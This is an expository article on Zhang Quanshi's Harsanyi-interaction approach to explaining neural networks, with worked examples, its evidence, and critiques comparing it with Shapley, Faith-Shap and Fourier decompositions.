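# Critiques and International Reception of Zhang Quanshi's Interaction-Based Explainable AI

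## What the program measures and how

Interaction-based explanation is a method in explainable AI, the study of why a neural network gave a particular output. The output is expressed as a sum of terms. Some terms belong to single parts of the input, such as one word of a sentence. Others belong to groups of parts and appear only when the whole group is present, much as "take it easy" has a meaning that none of its words has alone. Zhang Quanshi and his students at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have worked on this method since about 2020. They claim that a small number of these terms usually accounts for a well-trained network's output on a given input.

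Zhang is an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where he leads the Lab for Interpretability and Theory-Driven Deep Learning. He received his doctorate from the University of Tokyo in 2014, then worked at the University of California, Los Angeles, under Song-Chun Zhu, with whom he wrote several papers on interpretable vision networks. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) counted more than fifteen papers on interactions from the lab in three years. The work also has funding, and the university lists among Zhang's projects a mathematical proof that concepts emerge in neural networks and a prototype system, with China Telecom's Shanghai company, for evaluating the interpretability of large models.

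Zhang's lab argues that explanation methods in its field rest on unrelated heuristics and that nobody has a ground truth to check them against. Zhang therefore looks for explanations backed by theorems. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) ask whether a network's complex inference logic can be explained "exhaustively and concisely as sparse symbolic patterns". A symbolic pattern is an explicit condition on the input, such as "these three words are all present". They distinguish this approach from mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network by its internal features and computations. They describe an interaction as a property of the whole network that can't be located in particular neurons.

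### From a network to a table of scores

The procedure starts from a single number, the score. For a network that classifies inputs, the lab usually uses the log odds of the correct class, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, 2 means about 88%, and −1.5 means about 18%. For a language model, the score is the log odds of the next token (a word or part of a word).

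The researcher then picks n input variables, the units treated as the parts of the input. In their 2026 experiments, Zhang and colleagues used ten variables for each image or text prompt and nine for each three-dimensional object. They chose the phrases in the prompts by hand. For images, they used a feature map, the grid of intermediate values that a network's early layers compute from the picture. They divided the map into 25 blocks, took the ten with the highest average activation as the variables, and left the other fifteen in place throughout. So a claim in this literature about "the input" can be about only ten selected parts of it.

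Most methods for explaining single outputs are attribution methods, which give each input variable a number for its share in the score. Measuring that share requires knowing the score without the variable, but an image network needs a value at every position, so the variable cannot simply be removed. Researchers instead mask the variable by replacing it with a baseline value, and treat the result as the input with that variable absent.

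The lab has used different baseline values for different kinds of data. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) used the average over the dataset for tabular data and for two collections of photographs. They used zero for the pixels of handwritten digits. For the parts of a three-dimensional object, they used the object's centre, so masking a motorbike's wheel moves all the wheel's points to the middle of the motorbike. In language models, Zhang and colleagues replace the token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model, with a fixed embedding meant to carry no information.

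Each of an input's n variables is either present or masked, which gives 2^n versions of the input. In the basic method, the lab runs the network on all of them (1,024 runs for ten variables), records the scores, and calculates everything else from those scores.

### The Shapley value

In an invented example, a network rates the sentiment of the two-word review "not good", where positive scores mean positive sentiment. The score is 0 with both words masked, 0 with only "not" visible, 2 with only "good" visible, and −1.5 with both visible. How much did each word contribute to the −1.5?

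The best-known answer comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a coalition's earnings among its players. Here the players are the words, and a word's Shapley value is the average change in the score from unmasking it, taken over every possible order of unmasking the words one at a time. If "not" comes first, the score stays at 0, and "good" then moves it to −1.5. If "good" comes first, the score rises to 2, and "not" then moves it to −1.5, a change of −3.5. The average for "not" is (0 − 3.5) / 2 = −1.75, and for "good" it is (−1.5 + 2) / 2 = 0.25. The two values add up to −1.5, the score with both words unmasked, as the rule requires.

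The Shapley value has four axioms. Efficiency means that the shares it assigns to variables always add up to the total change in score. Symmetry gives equal shares to variables that contribute equally to every coalition, nullity gives nothing to a variable that never changes the score, and linearity means that the shares for a sum of two scores are the sums of the shares for each score. On the website of the Lab for Interpretability and Theory-Driven Deep Learning, Zhang counts the Shapley value among the few solid results in explainable AI because of these axioms.

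In the example, however, the word "not" receives −1.75 although it has no effect on its own. A reader who sees only −1.75 and 0.25 cannot tell that the whole negative effect comes from the combination.

### The Harsanyi interaction

The lab's basic quantity keeps the combination as a separate term. It is the Harsanyi dividend, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1963, also for games. Let u(T) be the score with only the variables in the set T unmasked, minus the score with everything masked. The subtraction just moves the starting point to zero. The Harsanyi interaction of a set S is then

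I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · u(T), with the sum running over every subset T of S,

where |S| is the number of variables in S. The sign in front of u(T) is plus if T leaves out an even number of S's members and minus if it leaves out an odd number. For a single variable the formula reduces to u itself. For a pair it gives u of the pair minus u of each member. For three variables one starts from the score of the triple, subtracts the scores of the three pairs and adds back the scores of the three single variables, since the pairs have removed each of those once too often.

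I(S) is what remains of u(S) after subtracting the interactions of all smaller sets inside S. An interaction of three words, for example, is the part of the score that no single word or pair among them accounts for.

In the example, I(not) = 0 and I(good) = 2. For the pair, I(not, good) = −1.5 − 0 − 2 = −3.5. The three interactions add up to −1.5, the same total as the Shapley values, but they place the negative effect in the combination of the two words. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) state in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* that the Shapley values can be computed from the Harsanyi interactions by dividing each interaction equally among its members and adding up each variable's shares. Each word therefore gets half of −3.5, which gives "not" 0 − 1.75 = −1.75 and "good" 2 − 1.75 = 0.25, as before. The interactions cannot be recovered from the Shapley values,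 because different sets of interactions can produce the same Shapley values.

Nearly every paper in the program uses the term "order" for the number of variables in an interaction, so I(good) has order 1 and I(not, good) has order 2. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts orders 1 to 3 as low and orders above 3 as high.

An interaction is salient if its absolute strength exceeds a threshold, which Li and Zhang set at 5% of the strongest interaction for that input. In the example, the strongest interaction has an absolute strength of 3.5, so the threshold is 0.175. "Good" and "not good" exceed it and are salient, while "not" falls short.

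Sparsity means that only a few of the 2^n possible interactions among n input variables are salient. Ten variables form 1,023 non-empty sets, and the lab typically reports a few dozen salient interactions for an input, though the count varies with the network and the threshold.

### Universal matching

The scores of the masked inputs went into the interactions, and one can get every one of them back. Take any set of unmasked variables, add up all the interactions that lie wholly inside it, and add the score of the fully masked input. The result is the network's score on that masked input, exactly. The lab's name for this identity is universal matching. In the example the fully masked score is 0, so the interactions alone suffice:

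| Unmasked words | Network's score | Interactions inside the set | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | none | 0 |
| "not" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "not" and "good" | −1.5 | 0, 2, −3.5 | −1.5 |

In their 2021 paper, Ren and colleagues proved that the identity holds for all 2^n masked versions of an input, and they consider the explanation faithful to the network for this reason. They point out that attribution methods cannot reproduce the scores of masked inputs. In the example, predicting from the Shapley value of "good" alone gives a score of 0.25 for the input with only "good" visible, but the network gives 2.

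The identity holds for any table of scores, including one from a poor network or from no network at all. If the last score in the table changes from −1.5 to 7, the pair's interaction becomes 7 − 0 − 2 = 5, and every row still matches because each interaction is defined as a remainder. The full list of interactions is also as long as the table of scores, so it is not a concise explanation. The lab therefore needs sparsity as well as matching, meaning that the salient interactions alone should come close to the network's score on every masked input. This is an empirical claim about trained networks, which the lab has also tried to prove as a theorem.

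### AND-OR interactions

A Harsanyi interaction is an AND pattern, active only when all its members are present. Some regularities fit this form badly. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) give the example "This movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough for a negative verdict. Suppose the score falls to −2 with either adjective alone and stays at −2 with both. Describing this with AND interactions takes −2 for each adjective and +2 for the pair, which corrects for double counting. A single OR interaction of −2, active when at least one adjective is present, gives the same scores. The lab's current method therefore splits the score on every masked input into two parts and explains one with AND interactions and the other with OR interactions.

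The network does not determine the split, and universal matching holds for any split. For "not good", assigning the whole score to the OR part gives interactions of −3.5 for "not", −1.5 for "good" and 3.5 for "not or good". Adding up the interactions that each masked input activates also reproduces all four scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. They start with half the score on each side, add an adjustable amount to one half and subtract it from the other, and search for the adjustments that minimize the total size of all interactions. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) describes the same search but adds a learned correction that removes small noise from the network's output before the calculation.

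In the newest formulation, Zhang and colleagues look for the AND and OR interactions with the smallest total size that match the network's score on every masked input within a set tolerance, rather than exactly. The tolerance is 2% of the average gap between the network's scores on a complete input and a fully masked one. In that paper, it also replaces the 5% rule as the threshold for salience. The networks they tested averaged between 10.2 and 79.1 salient interactions per input. These counts cannot be compared directly with those in the older papers, because the search now favours short lists.

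Critics dispute four points in this procedure, though much of the criticism concerns masking methods in general rather than Zhang's papers. Every score in the table except that of the complete input depends on the baseline values, so a different choice of baseline could produce a different explanation. A sentence with half its words blanked out may be out-of-distribution, or unlike anything in the training data, and a network's response to it may reveal little about how the network handles ordinary sentences. The number of runs doubles with each added variable and passes a million at twenty, which makes the method hard to apply to long documents or detailed images. The lab's proofs of sparsity hold only under certain conditions, including that the average score rises as more variables are unmasked, and real networks may not meet these conditions.

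## The case for interactions as a network's inference patterns

Researchers explained networks by concepts before Zhang's lab did, but they took the concepts from people. David Bau and colleagues examined how filters in an image network, its learned pattern detectors, relate to visual concepts. Been Kim and colleagues searched a network's intermediate layers for a direction that matches a concept defined by hand. Ren and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on proving sparsity, object that such work does not address the basic issue. A researcher who looks for "wheel" and finds a filter that responds to wheels learns something about that filter, but not whether the network's score breaks down into concepts at all, or how many it would take.

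The lab does not define a human concept, which Ren and colleagues regard as an open problem for cognitive science, neuroscience and mathematics. They ask a narrower question instead, whether a fairly small set of patterns can account for how a network's score changes across masked versions of an input. If so, they count those patterns as the network's concepts, whether or not a person would have thought of them. Over the years the lab has called them interactive concepts, interaction primitives and symbolic patterns, all of which refer to salient interactions.

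### Matching and sparsity

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the network reaches its output, which is hard to check when nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. Ren and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on sparse concepts, propose testing whether the explanation predicts the network's output. They draw the interactions as a graph with an on-off switch for each input variable, and argue that if the graph gives the network's score for all 2^n settings of the n switches, it encodes the same logic as the network. They call the graph causal only in the sense that the network's output depends mathematically on its input, and make no claim about causes in the world.

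A graph with every interaction in it always passes this check, as the previous section showed, so the argument also requires the graph to be sparse. Ten variables give 1,024 scores, and thirty numbers could not reproduce them if the scores had no structure. If thirty interactions come close to reproducing all 1,024, those interactions capture some regularity in the network's behaviour. This is the lab's strongest argument, and it makes the whole claim depend on experiments that could have failed.

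Ren and colleagues keep the Harsanyi values as the formula gives them, rather than fitting whatever weights best reproduce the scores. They do this because Harsanyi values satisfy seven axioms from game theory, including the efficiency, symmetry and linearity axioms used to justify the Shapley value, while freely fitted weights have no agreed meaning. To draw up the short list, they delete interactions one at a time, each time removing the one that least worsens the match to the scores. They found that 10 to 100 interactions were enough for most of the networks they tried, and they could shorten the lists further by tuning the baseline values.

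In the 2023 paper, Ren and colleagues attribute the simple behavior of a network with millions of parameters to its task. A classifier that has to handle partly hidden objects must change its confidence smoothly as parts disappear, and they try to prove that any network whose confidence changes this way has sparse interactions, whatever its architecture.

### Tests with known answers

In their 2021 paper, Ren and colleagues trained text networks to judge sentiment and grammatical acceptability, image networks to recognise handwritten digits and faces, and small networks and decision-tree models on tables about income, bicycle hire and television news. They traced one of the grammar model's errors to the interaction between "she" and "was", which counted against the sentence even though "she was" is correct English. An engineer could act on such a finding, but a few examples can't show how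 often the method produces one.

The true patterns in most networks are unknown, so the team also used functions whose patterns are known. One is y = x1x3 + x3x4x5 + x4x6, where each x is 0 or 1. Its true patterns are {1, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 6}, since a product of zeros and ones is an AND. The team compared the true patterns with an equal number of the strongest interactions. The score was the number of patterns on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so a perfect score was 1. Harsanyi interactions scored 1.00 on functions of this kind, against 0.61 for the Shapley interaction index, an older measure from game theory. But the Harsanyi formula recovers the coefficients of such a function by simple algebra, so a perfect score shows only that the code works. The team ran a better test on two five-layer networks trained to imitate functions built from ANDs and ORs. Harsanyi interactions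 scored 0.97 and 0.98 on these networks, and the Shapley interaction index scored 0.87 and 0.90. This advantage is fairly small and comes from artificial tasks.

In a second comparison, the team measured each method's average squared error in predicting the network's scores on masked inputs. For a five-layer network on the income data, the error was 55.6 for Shapley values, 638.7 for a method that masks one variable at a time, and about 0.00000000001 for the Harsanyi interactions. The gap is less impressive than it looks, because universal matching guarantees that Harsanyi interactions have zero error on any network, up to rounding.

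### Do the same patterns come back?

Li and Zhang themselves raised the sceptic's worry that the interactions might be "just a mathematical game", a way of rewriting the output that corresponds to nothing the network has learned. They reasoned that real concepts should be few, recur across inputs, appear in other networks trained for the same task, and push the output in a consistent direction. There would be no reason to expect an artefact of the formula to meet all four conditions.

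Li and Zhang tested these properties on tic-tac-toe positions, Wi-Fi signal strengths used to locate a person indoors, handwritten digits, photographs of faces and birds, and three-dimensional objects. The networks ranged from five-layer ones for the tic-tac-toe and Wi-Fi data to standard image classifiers such as ResNet and VGG. For the three-dimensional objects, the input variables were 8 to 10 annotated parts such as a wheel or a seat. In the sparsity test, they found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input.

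To test whether interactions recur across inputs, they compiled a dictionary of those most often salient within one category, with the salience threshold here set at 10% of the strongest interaction. Dictionaries of 30 to 100 entries covered more than 60–80% of the salient interactions in an average input. This is well above chance, since a motorbike in their data has nine parts, which form 511 non-empty sets, and a random dictionary of the same size would cover about 6–20%. However, the result relies on variables that keep their identity from one input to the next, such as a front wheel or the centre square of a board, and none of the datasets consisted of text.

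To test whether interactions transfer between networks, Li and Zhang trained pairs of networks on the same task, some with the same architecture but different random starting values and some with different architectures. They measured the share of one network's salient interactions that were also salient in the other. The share was about 0.5 with a lenient threshold and rose to about 0.95 when they counted only interactions with at least 30% of the strongest one's strength. For random sets of the same size, it was below 0.05. The strongest patterns therefore recur across networks, but at the usual 5% threshold, up to half of the interactions the method lists may be specific to one network.

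The 2021 paper reports a less favourable result from a stricter comparison. Ren and colleagues compared the strengths of all interactions in two networks, so that weak interactions and differences in size counted too. A score of 1 would mean the networks were identical. Pairs of ordinary five-layer networks that differed only in their starting values scored 0.37, 0.25 and 0.38 on the three tables. Adversarial training, in which the network practises on inputs altered to mislead it, raised these scores to 0.50, 0.47 and 0.63 and also made the interactions sparser. The lab treats this as a finding about adversarial training, but the low scores for ordinary networks also mean that two networks trained in the same way can have rather different interactions overall.

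The fourth property, which Li and Zhang call discrimination power, is how consistently an interaction pushes a category's score in one direction. They took the inputs of one category in which a given interaction was salient and counted how often it raised or lowered that category's score. They then divided the larger count by the total, which gives 0.5 for an interaction that raises and lowers the score equally often and 1 for one that always pushes it the same way. The average, with more weight on frequent interactions, was usually above 0.8. In one network, the combination of light, front wheel and middle frame raised the motorbike score in all five motorbikes shown. The measure reflects consistency within a category, so an interaction could score well without distinguishing motorbikes from bicycles.

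The best evidence against the "mathematical game" comes from cases in which the patterns failed to appear. Li and Zhang assigned random labels to part of the Wi-Fi training data and, separately, added random noise to the inputs. Universal matching holds for these networks as for all others, but as the noise increased, the interactions recurred less across inputs and their direction became less consistent. In a third experiment, they coloured all the birds blue and all the backgrounds red, so that colour alone gave the answer, and interactions among several image regions then made up a much smaller share of the total strength. The formula was the same throughout, so the differences must come from what the networks had learned. However, the two noise experiments used only one small tabular dataset and one type of five-layer network, so it's unclear how far the result applies to large models.

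By then, the lab had already examined whether a few interactions could reproduce a large language model's output on masked sentences. *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled* (2023) reported that the error usually fell as the lab added more interactions.

### Interactions that several networks share

If an explanation uses only AND interactions, the scores on the masked inputs determine every interaction, so Ren and colleagues could call their explanation the unique faithful one. The lab gave up that uniqueness when it added OR interactions, and its explanations now depend on how a search splits the score between the two types.

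Chen and colleagues showed how unstable that search can be. They ran it twice on the language model BERT, using the same sentence from a collection of film reviews but different starting values. Only 21% of the 100 strongest interactions from each run overlapped. This is a serious problem for the lab's own argument, because both lists were sparse and both matched the model. Chen and colleagues conclude that these two properties aren't enough, and that faithful interactions should also be shared by different networks for the same task.

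Their remedy is to explain several networks at once. For each set of variables, the search counts only the largest interaction strength among the networks, and it minimizes the sum of these maxima:

Σ over S of max(|I₁(S)|, |I₂(S)|, …),

with one such sum for the AND interactions and another for the OR interactions. Suppose one network has an interaction of strength 3.5 between "not" and "good". If a second network has an interaction of strength 3 between the same two words, the pair costs 3.5. If the second network's interaction involves other words, the cost is 3.5 + 3 = 6.5. The search therefore favours explanations in which the networks agree. A smaller penalty on all interactions keeps it from producing many weak, redundant ones.

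Chen and colleagues tried this on three pairs of networks: two sizes of BERT that judge the sentiment of sentences, the language models LLaMA and OPT-1.3B predicting the next word of a text, and the image networks ResNet-20 and VGG-16 recognising the digit 3. For the digits, they used only a few important patches as variables to limit the computation. The networks in each pair shared more interactions than under the old search, though the interactions were slightly less sparse. Interactions among few variables were shared more often than those among many. This fits another result in the paper, that random noise in a network's output has 2^k times the variance in an interaction among k variables. For an interaction among eight words, the variance is 256 times that in the output.

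Chen and colleagues infer from the agreement between ResNet-20 and VGG-16, which have quite different architectures, that each task probably has a set of "ultimate interactions" on which well-trained networks converge. The experiment gives this only modest support, because the search rewards agreement and starts by assuming that the networks split their scores in similar ways, so some of the agreement was built in. The overlap Li and Zhang found between networks is better evidence, since their method did not search for it. But the joint search does show that there are sparse explanations that match each network and largely agree with each other. The lab's later work, including its 2026 study of fine-tuning in language models, builds on the same AND-OR framework.

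### Fourteen attribution methods in one formula

The lab also argues that interactions underlie existing explanation methods. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) start from the Taylor expansion, which writes a smooth function as a sum of terms built from each variable's distance to a fixed point, here the baseline. A term such as (x₁ − b₁)² contains one variable and belongs to that variable's independent effect. A term such as (x₁ − b₁)²(x₂ − b₂) contains two and becomes zero when either variable takes its baseline value, just as an AND pattern disappears when any of its variables is masked. Deng and colleagues prove that all the terms containing exactly the variables in a set S add up to the Harsanyi interaction of S.

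An attribution method then amounts to a rule for handing out these effects. The attribution of variable i is

a_i = Σ_j w_ij ψ(j) + Σ_S w_iS J(S),

where ψ(j) is the independent effect of variable j, J(S) is the interaction of the set S, and the weights w depend on the method. Their example is a network that recognises a study room with the score 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each object counts as 1 if present. With all three present, the score is 5. The Shapley value splits the interaction of 2 equally among its members. Occlusion-1, which masks one variable and records the drop in the score, credits each member with the whole interaction:

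| Method | Book | Desk | Lamp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 5 |
| Occlusion-1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Deng and colleagues work out the weights for fourteen methods and judge the methods by three principles. A method should cover almost all of the expansion, give no share of an effect to a variable that had no part in it, and distribute each effect exactly once. Six methods meet all three principles, including the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients, which averages the network's sensitivity along a path from the baseline to the input. Occlusion-1 breaks the last principle, as its total of 9 shows. Grad-CAM, a popular method for drawing heat maps on images, uses only the simplest terms of the expansion.

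The derivation lets researchers describe dissimilar methods in the same terms, and it explains why the methods disagree. It is weaker as evidence that networks actually compute interactions. Many functions have a Taylor expansion, including ones that no network ever learned, and the weights of some methods vary with the network and the input, so the general formula rules out very little. The substantive claims are the specific weights that Deng and colleagues derive for each method. Their numerical check covered seven of the fourteen methods, on a simple polynomial and a three-layer network for handwritten digits, with errors of at most 2.69%. They chose baselines close to the input, where a Taylor expansion with only first- and second-order terms is likely to be accurate. They also say that meeting the three principles does not make an attribution ideal.

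### What the lab leaves open

Ren and colleagues concede at the end of the 2023 paper that, after more than twenty papers, it is "still hard to say that the interaction is the ultimate explanation" of a network. They name four challenges: to use interactions to summarize how a network changes during training, to tell memorization from logical reasoning, to evaluate and learn from the details of a network's decisions, and to identify which interactions generalize so as to improve performance. Li and Zhang had ended their paper with much the same list.

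Chen and colleagues' joint search addresses one part of the fourth challenge, finding interactions that generalize. It does not use those interactions to improve a network's performance, and Chen and colleagues still list that problem as unsolved, along with the other three challenges.

The lab's boldest later claim is that interactions can explain how a network's inference changes as it trains. In *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs*, Zhou, Ren and Zhang (2025) ask whether interactions can serve as a first-principles explanation, meaning one that derives a network's behaviour from basic units instead of describing it case by case. Their answer, given in the subtitle, is that "interactions explain the learning dynamics". The claim follows the lab's earlier finding that networks learn interactions among few variables more easily than interactions among many. If the claim holds,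 researchers could follow training by tracking which patterns a network gains and loses, instead of relying on the usual curve of falling error. That would answer the first of the four challenges. It would also make the evidence discussed above more important, because this theory of training depends on interactions being the right units.

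## The case that an exact decomposition is not yet an explanation

A sceptic can accept every calculation in the lab's papers and still doubt that interactions are the right units for explaining a network. An exact match between interactions and scores may prove very little. ANDs may be just one of several possible building blocks. A pattern in a network's responses need not correspond to a human concept, or to anything inside the network. Critics of Shapley values have published related objections, but they were not addressing Zhang's work, and only some of their findings apply to Harsanyi interactions.

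### A match that no network can fail

Universal matching holds even for a table of random numbers, so it can't show that a network "encodes" interactions, just as writing a price in binary doesn't show that the shopkeeper calculated it in binary.

In their 2021 paper, Ren and colleagues also present the match as a way to predict the network's output on randomly masked inputs. But for ten variables, the formula needs all 1,024 scores to produce the interactions, so the full graph only returns what the researcher has already measured. They also call tuning the baseline values the safest way to shorten the list of interactions, because the match stays perfect whatever baseline they choose and only the sizes of the interactions change. A perfect match therefore gives no reason to prefer the explanation from one baseline to the explanation from another.

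Li and Zhang conceded that the lab's earlier work had not sufficiently supported its claim. They answered the objection by citing sparsity and transfer, properties that a network can lack.

Sparsity does rule out the random table of scores. Chen and colleagues' result on noise implies that, if the scores were independent random numbers with the same spread, an interaction among six variables would have eight times the spread of a single score. By a rough calculation, well over half of the 1,023 interactions would pass the 5% threshold. Li and Zhang's count of 20 to 80 is therefore a real finding about trained networks.

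It's less clear what the finding means. A weighted sum of ten variables has at most ten interactions, all of order 1, but that doesn't mean a linear regression has discovered concepts. A short list of interactions shows that the network responds to masking in a fairly simple way. The claim that the network has learned these patterns as units depends much more on the transfer experiments. Li and Zhang concede that they can't prove that transferable concepts emerge, and that a proof may not exist. The identity objection therefore undermines the theorem as evidence for this claim, but it doesn't refute the experimental evidence.

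### Why ANDs?

Whether a list is short depends on the building blocks used, and game theory offers several sets. In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) compared interaction indices, which assign numbers to groups of variables. The four Shapley axioms allow only one rule for single variables, but Tsai and colleagues point out that the axioms' natural extensions to groups allow many, so each index needs a further assumption.

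The Shapley interaction index adds a recursive rule that derives the values of larger groups from those of smaller ones, but it does not satisfy efficiency. The Shapley-Taylor index satisfies efficiency but assigns the effects of large groups to the largest groups the researcher allows. Faith-Shap, proposed by Tsai and colleagues, also satisfies efficiency. Its values are those whose sums come closest to the scores on all masked inputs, in a weighted fit with a cap on group size.

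The differences show up in a score that equals 1 when three variables are all present and 0 otherwise. If the researcher caps groups at two variables for the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap, the indices give:

| Index | Each single variable | Each pair | The triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi, no cap | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 0 | 1/3 | not allowed |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | −1/6 | 1/2 | not allowed |

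Every row adds up to 1, the score of the complete input. With only two variables visible, the true score is 0, but Shapley-Taylor predicts 1/3 and Faith-Shap predicts 1/2 − 1/6 − 1/6 = 1/6. Harsanyi correctly predicts 0 because it includes the three-variable interaction. Without interactions above pairs, Harsanyi would predict 0 for every input.

The lab defends its choice with seven axioms, but one of them already favours ANDs. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023), an alternative title for the lab's paper on proving sparsity, sets out this "interaction distribution" axiom, which requires a pure AND function to have exactly one non-zero interaction. Every table of scores is a weighted sum of ANDs, as Tsai and colleagues note, so this axiom and linearity together determine every interaction value. The uniqueness of the Harsanyi interaction therefore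 comes largely from the decision to count an AND as one unit.

One could decide otherwise. The Fourier expansion uses parities, which depend on whether the number of masked variables in a set is even or odd. Let s be +1 for an unmasked variable and −1 for a masked one. The parity of a set is the product of its s values, and every table of scores is also a weighted sum of parities, with exactly one possible set of weights. The three-variable AND then becomes

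AND = ⅛ (1 + s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃ + s₁s₂s₃).

Going the other way, let x be 1 for an unmasked variable and 0 for a masked one, so that products of x values are ANDs. The parity of three variables is

s₁s₂s₃ = −1 + 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 4(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 8x₁x₂x₃.

| Function of three variables | Harsanyi terms | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|
| AND | one, of size 1 | eight, each of size 1/8 |
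| Parity | eight, of sizes 1, 2, 4 and 8 | one, of size 1 |

The eight terms include the constant, which in the Harsanyi case is the score of the fully masked input. Both expansions reproduce all eight scores. The gap is much larger for the parity of ten variables, which has one Fourier term but 386 interactions that pass the lab's 5% threshold. Whether a function is sparse depends partly on the basis, the set of building blocks used to write it.

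The lab has a good reply to this. A network that behaved like a parity would have produced a long list of interactions, and the networks it tested mostly produced short ones. A second, weaker reply is that Harsanyi interactions seem more elementary, which is suggested by Ren and colleagues' 2021 proof that the Shapley value, the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index all redistribute them. But one can also calculate all three indices from the Fourier terms, because those terms determine the whole table of scores too.

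A short list of Harsanyi interactions depends much more on choosing the right basis when the patterns are high-order. An AND of two variables takes only four Fourier terms, while an AND of ten takes 1,024. If a network's score on ten variables consists of thirty pairwise ANDs, the Fourier expansion needs at most 41 terms: thirty pairs, ten single variables and a constant. A network with mostly low-order interactions is therefore fairly sparse in both bases, and some researchers have built fast algorithms on the assumption that there are few Fourier terms. This sparsity is a robust fact about the network, but it gives no special support to ANDs.

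The lab has also changed its building blocks to get shorter lists of interactions. Li and Zhang say they separate out OR interactions "to pursue higher sparsity". Writing an OR of three variables using only ANDs takes seven AND terms, each with a coefficient of 1 or −1, so adding ORs can shorten the list considerably. It's reasonable to add a building block that fits the data better, but some of the reported sparsity then comes from choosing building blocks that produce it. The lab's tests with known answers can't settle the matter, because the team built the test functions from ANDs and ORs.

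### Negative interactions and the KAIST paper

Researchers at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) have examined a related problem in the Shapley value. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, a paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations, rewrite a variable's Shapley value as its individual effect plus a weighted sum of its pairwise interactions with the other variables. When two variables do the same job, or the output is already near its ceiling, their interaction is negative and pulls both values down. Chang and colleagues give this example, in which each x is 0 or 1:

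f = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈).

With every variable present, x₈ supplies the 7 in the second bracket and x₄ supplies the 4 in the first. Yet the Shapley value of x₈ is only 2.5, while that of x₄ is 3.25, because the credit for x₈ is split with three close substitutes. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the efficiency axiom, which requires the shares to add up to the total. Their alternative, Aggregated Positive Interactions, drops the negative interactions and gives x₈ a value of 7 and x₄ a value of 4, but the shares no longer have to add up to the total.

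They also tested the new rule on an image classifier, with each picture cut into 400 patches. They restored the patches in order of attribution until the classifier's output nearly matched its output for the whole picture. This took about 203 patches on average with the new rule and between 272 and 343 with three existing methods. They acknowledge that KernelSHAP, a standard way of estimating Shapley values, sometimes scored better on another measure.

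Chang and colleagues mention Zhang's program in only one sentence, in an appendix on related work, without endorsing or criticizing it. They cite three of the lab's papers as attempts to explain a network's reasoning through interactions.

Their argument doesn't transfer directly either. Undervaluation arises when a rule combines a variable's positive and negative effects into one number, whereas the Harsanyi decomposition lists them separately. It gives x₈ a term of 7 and the pair of x₅ and x₈ a term of −6, so a reader can see both the effect of x₈ and its redundancy with x₅. However, representing the second bracket alone takes 15 AND terms.

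An AND-OR explanation is far shorter. The second bracket equals an OR of strength 6 over its four variables plus a separate effect of 1 for x₈. The first equals an OR of strength 1 plus a separate effect of 3 for x₄. In the AND list, the separate effects were 7 for x₈ and 4 for x₄. Both lists match every score exactly, but ranking the two variables by their own terms puts x₈ first in the AND list and x₄ first in the AND-OR list. A variable's apparent "own" effect therefore depends on which combinations the researcher allows alongside it.

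### From a pattern to a concept

The lab defines salient interactions as concepts, so experiments can show only how far these "concepts" behave like ordinary ones. Readers immediately recognise the concept in Li and Zhang's example, the phrase "green hand", whose two words together mean a beginner. But an interaction among three patches of a photograph may pass the same salience threshold without corresponding to anything a person could name. Li and Zhang claim only partial agreement with human intuition, and none of their four tests used human judges.

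The gap between an interaction and a mechanism is wider, because interactions depend only on a network's scores. Two networks with the same scores have the same interactions, whatever happens inside them. One network might produce the −3.5 for "not good" in the earlier example because it memorised the phrase, and another because it applies a general rule that "not" reverses the adjective after it. If both give the same four scores, a researcher cannot tell them apart by their interactions, and would have to test them on "not bad" or look inside them, as researchers do in mechanistic interpretability.

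Zhang's lab does not claim to have found mechanisms, and a description of a network's behaviour can be useful without explaining the mechanism behind it, particularly for comparing networks with different architectures. But words such as "encodes" and "inference logic" suggest more than the scores can support.

People may also want a different kind of explanation. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) draw on social science to argue that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that they prefer necessary causes. In their example, a beetle grows long wings at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations. Only the temperature is necessary, so people prefer it as the explanation. Kumar and colleagues consider an additive division of credit a poor fit for this kind of explanation.

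The Harsanyi list does somewhat better. For a beetle with both mutations at the right temperature, coding long wings as 1, the nonzero interactions are 1 for temperature with the first mutation, 1 for temperature with the second, and −1 for all three factors together. Every nonzero interaction includes temperature, so an attentive reader can infer that temperature is necessary for long wings. The Shapley values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, which look like degrees of influence.

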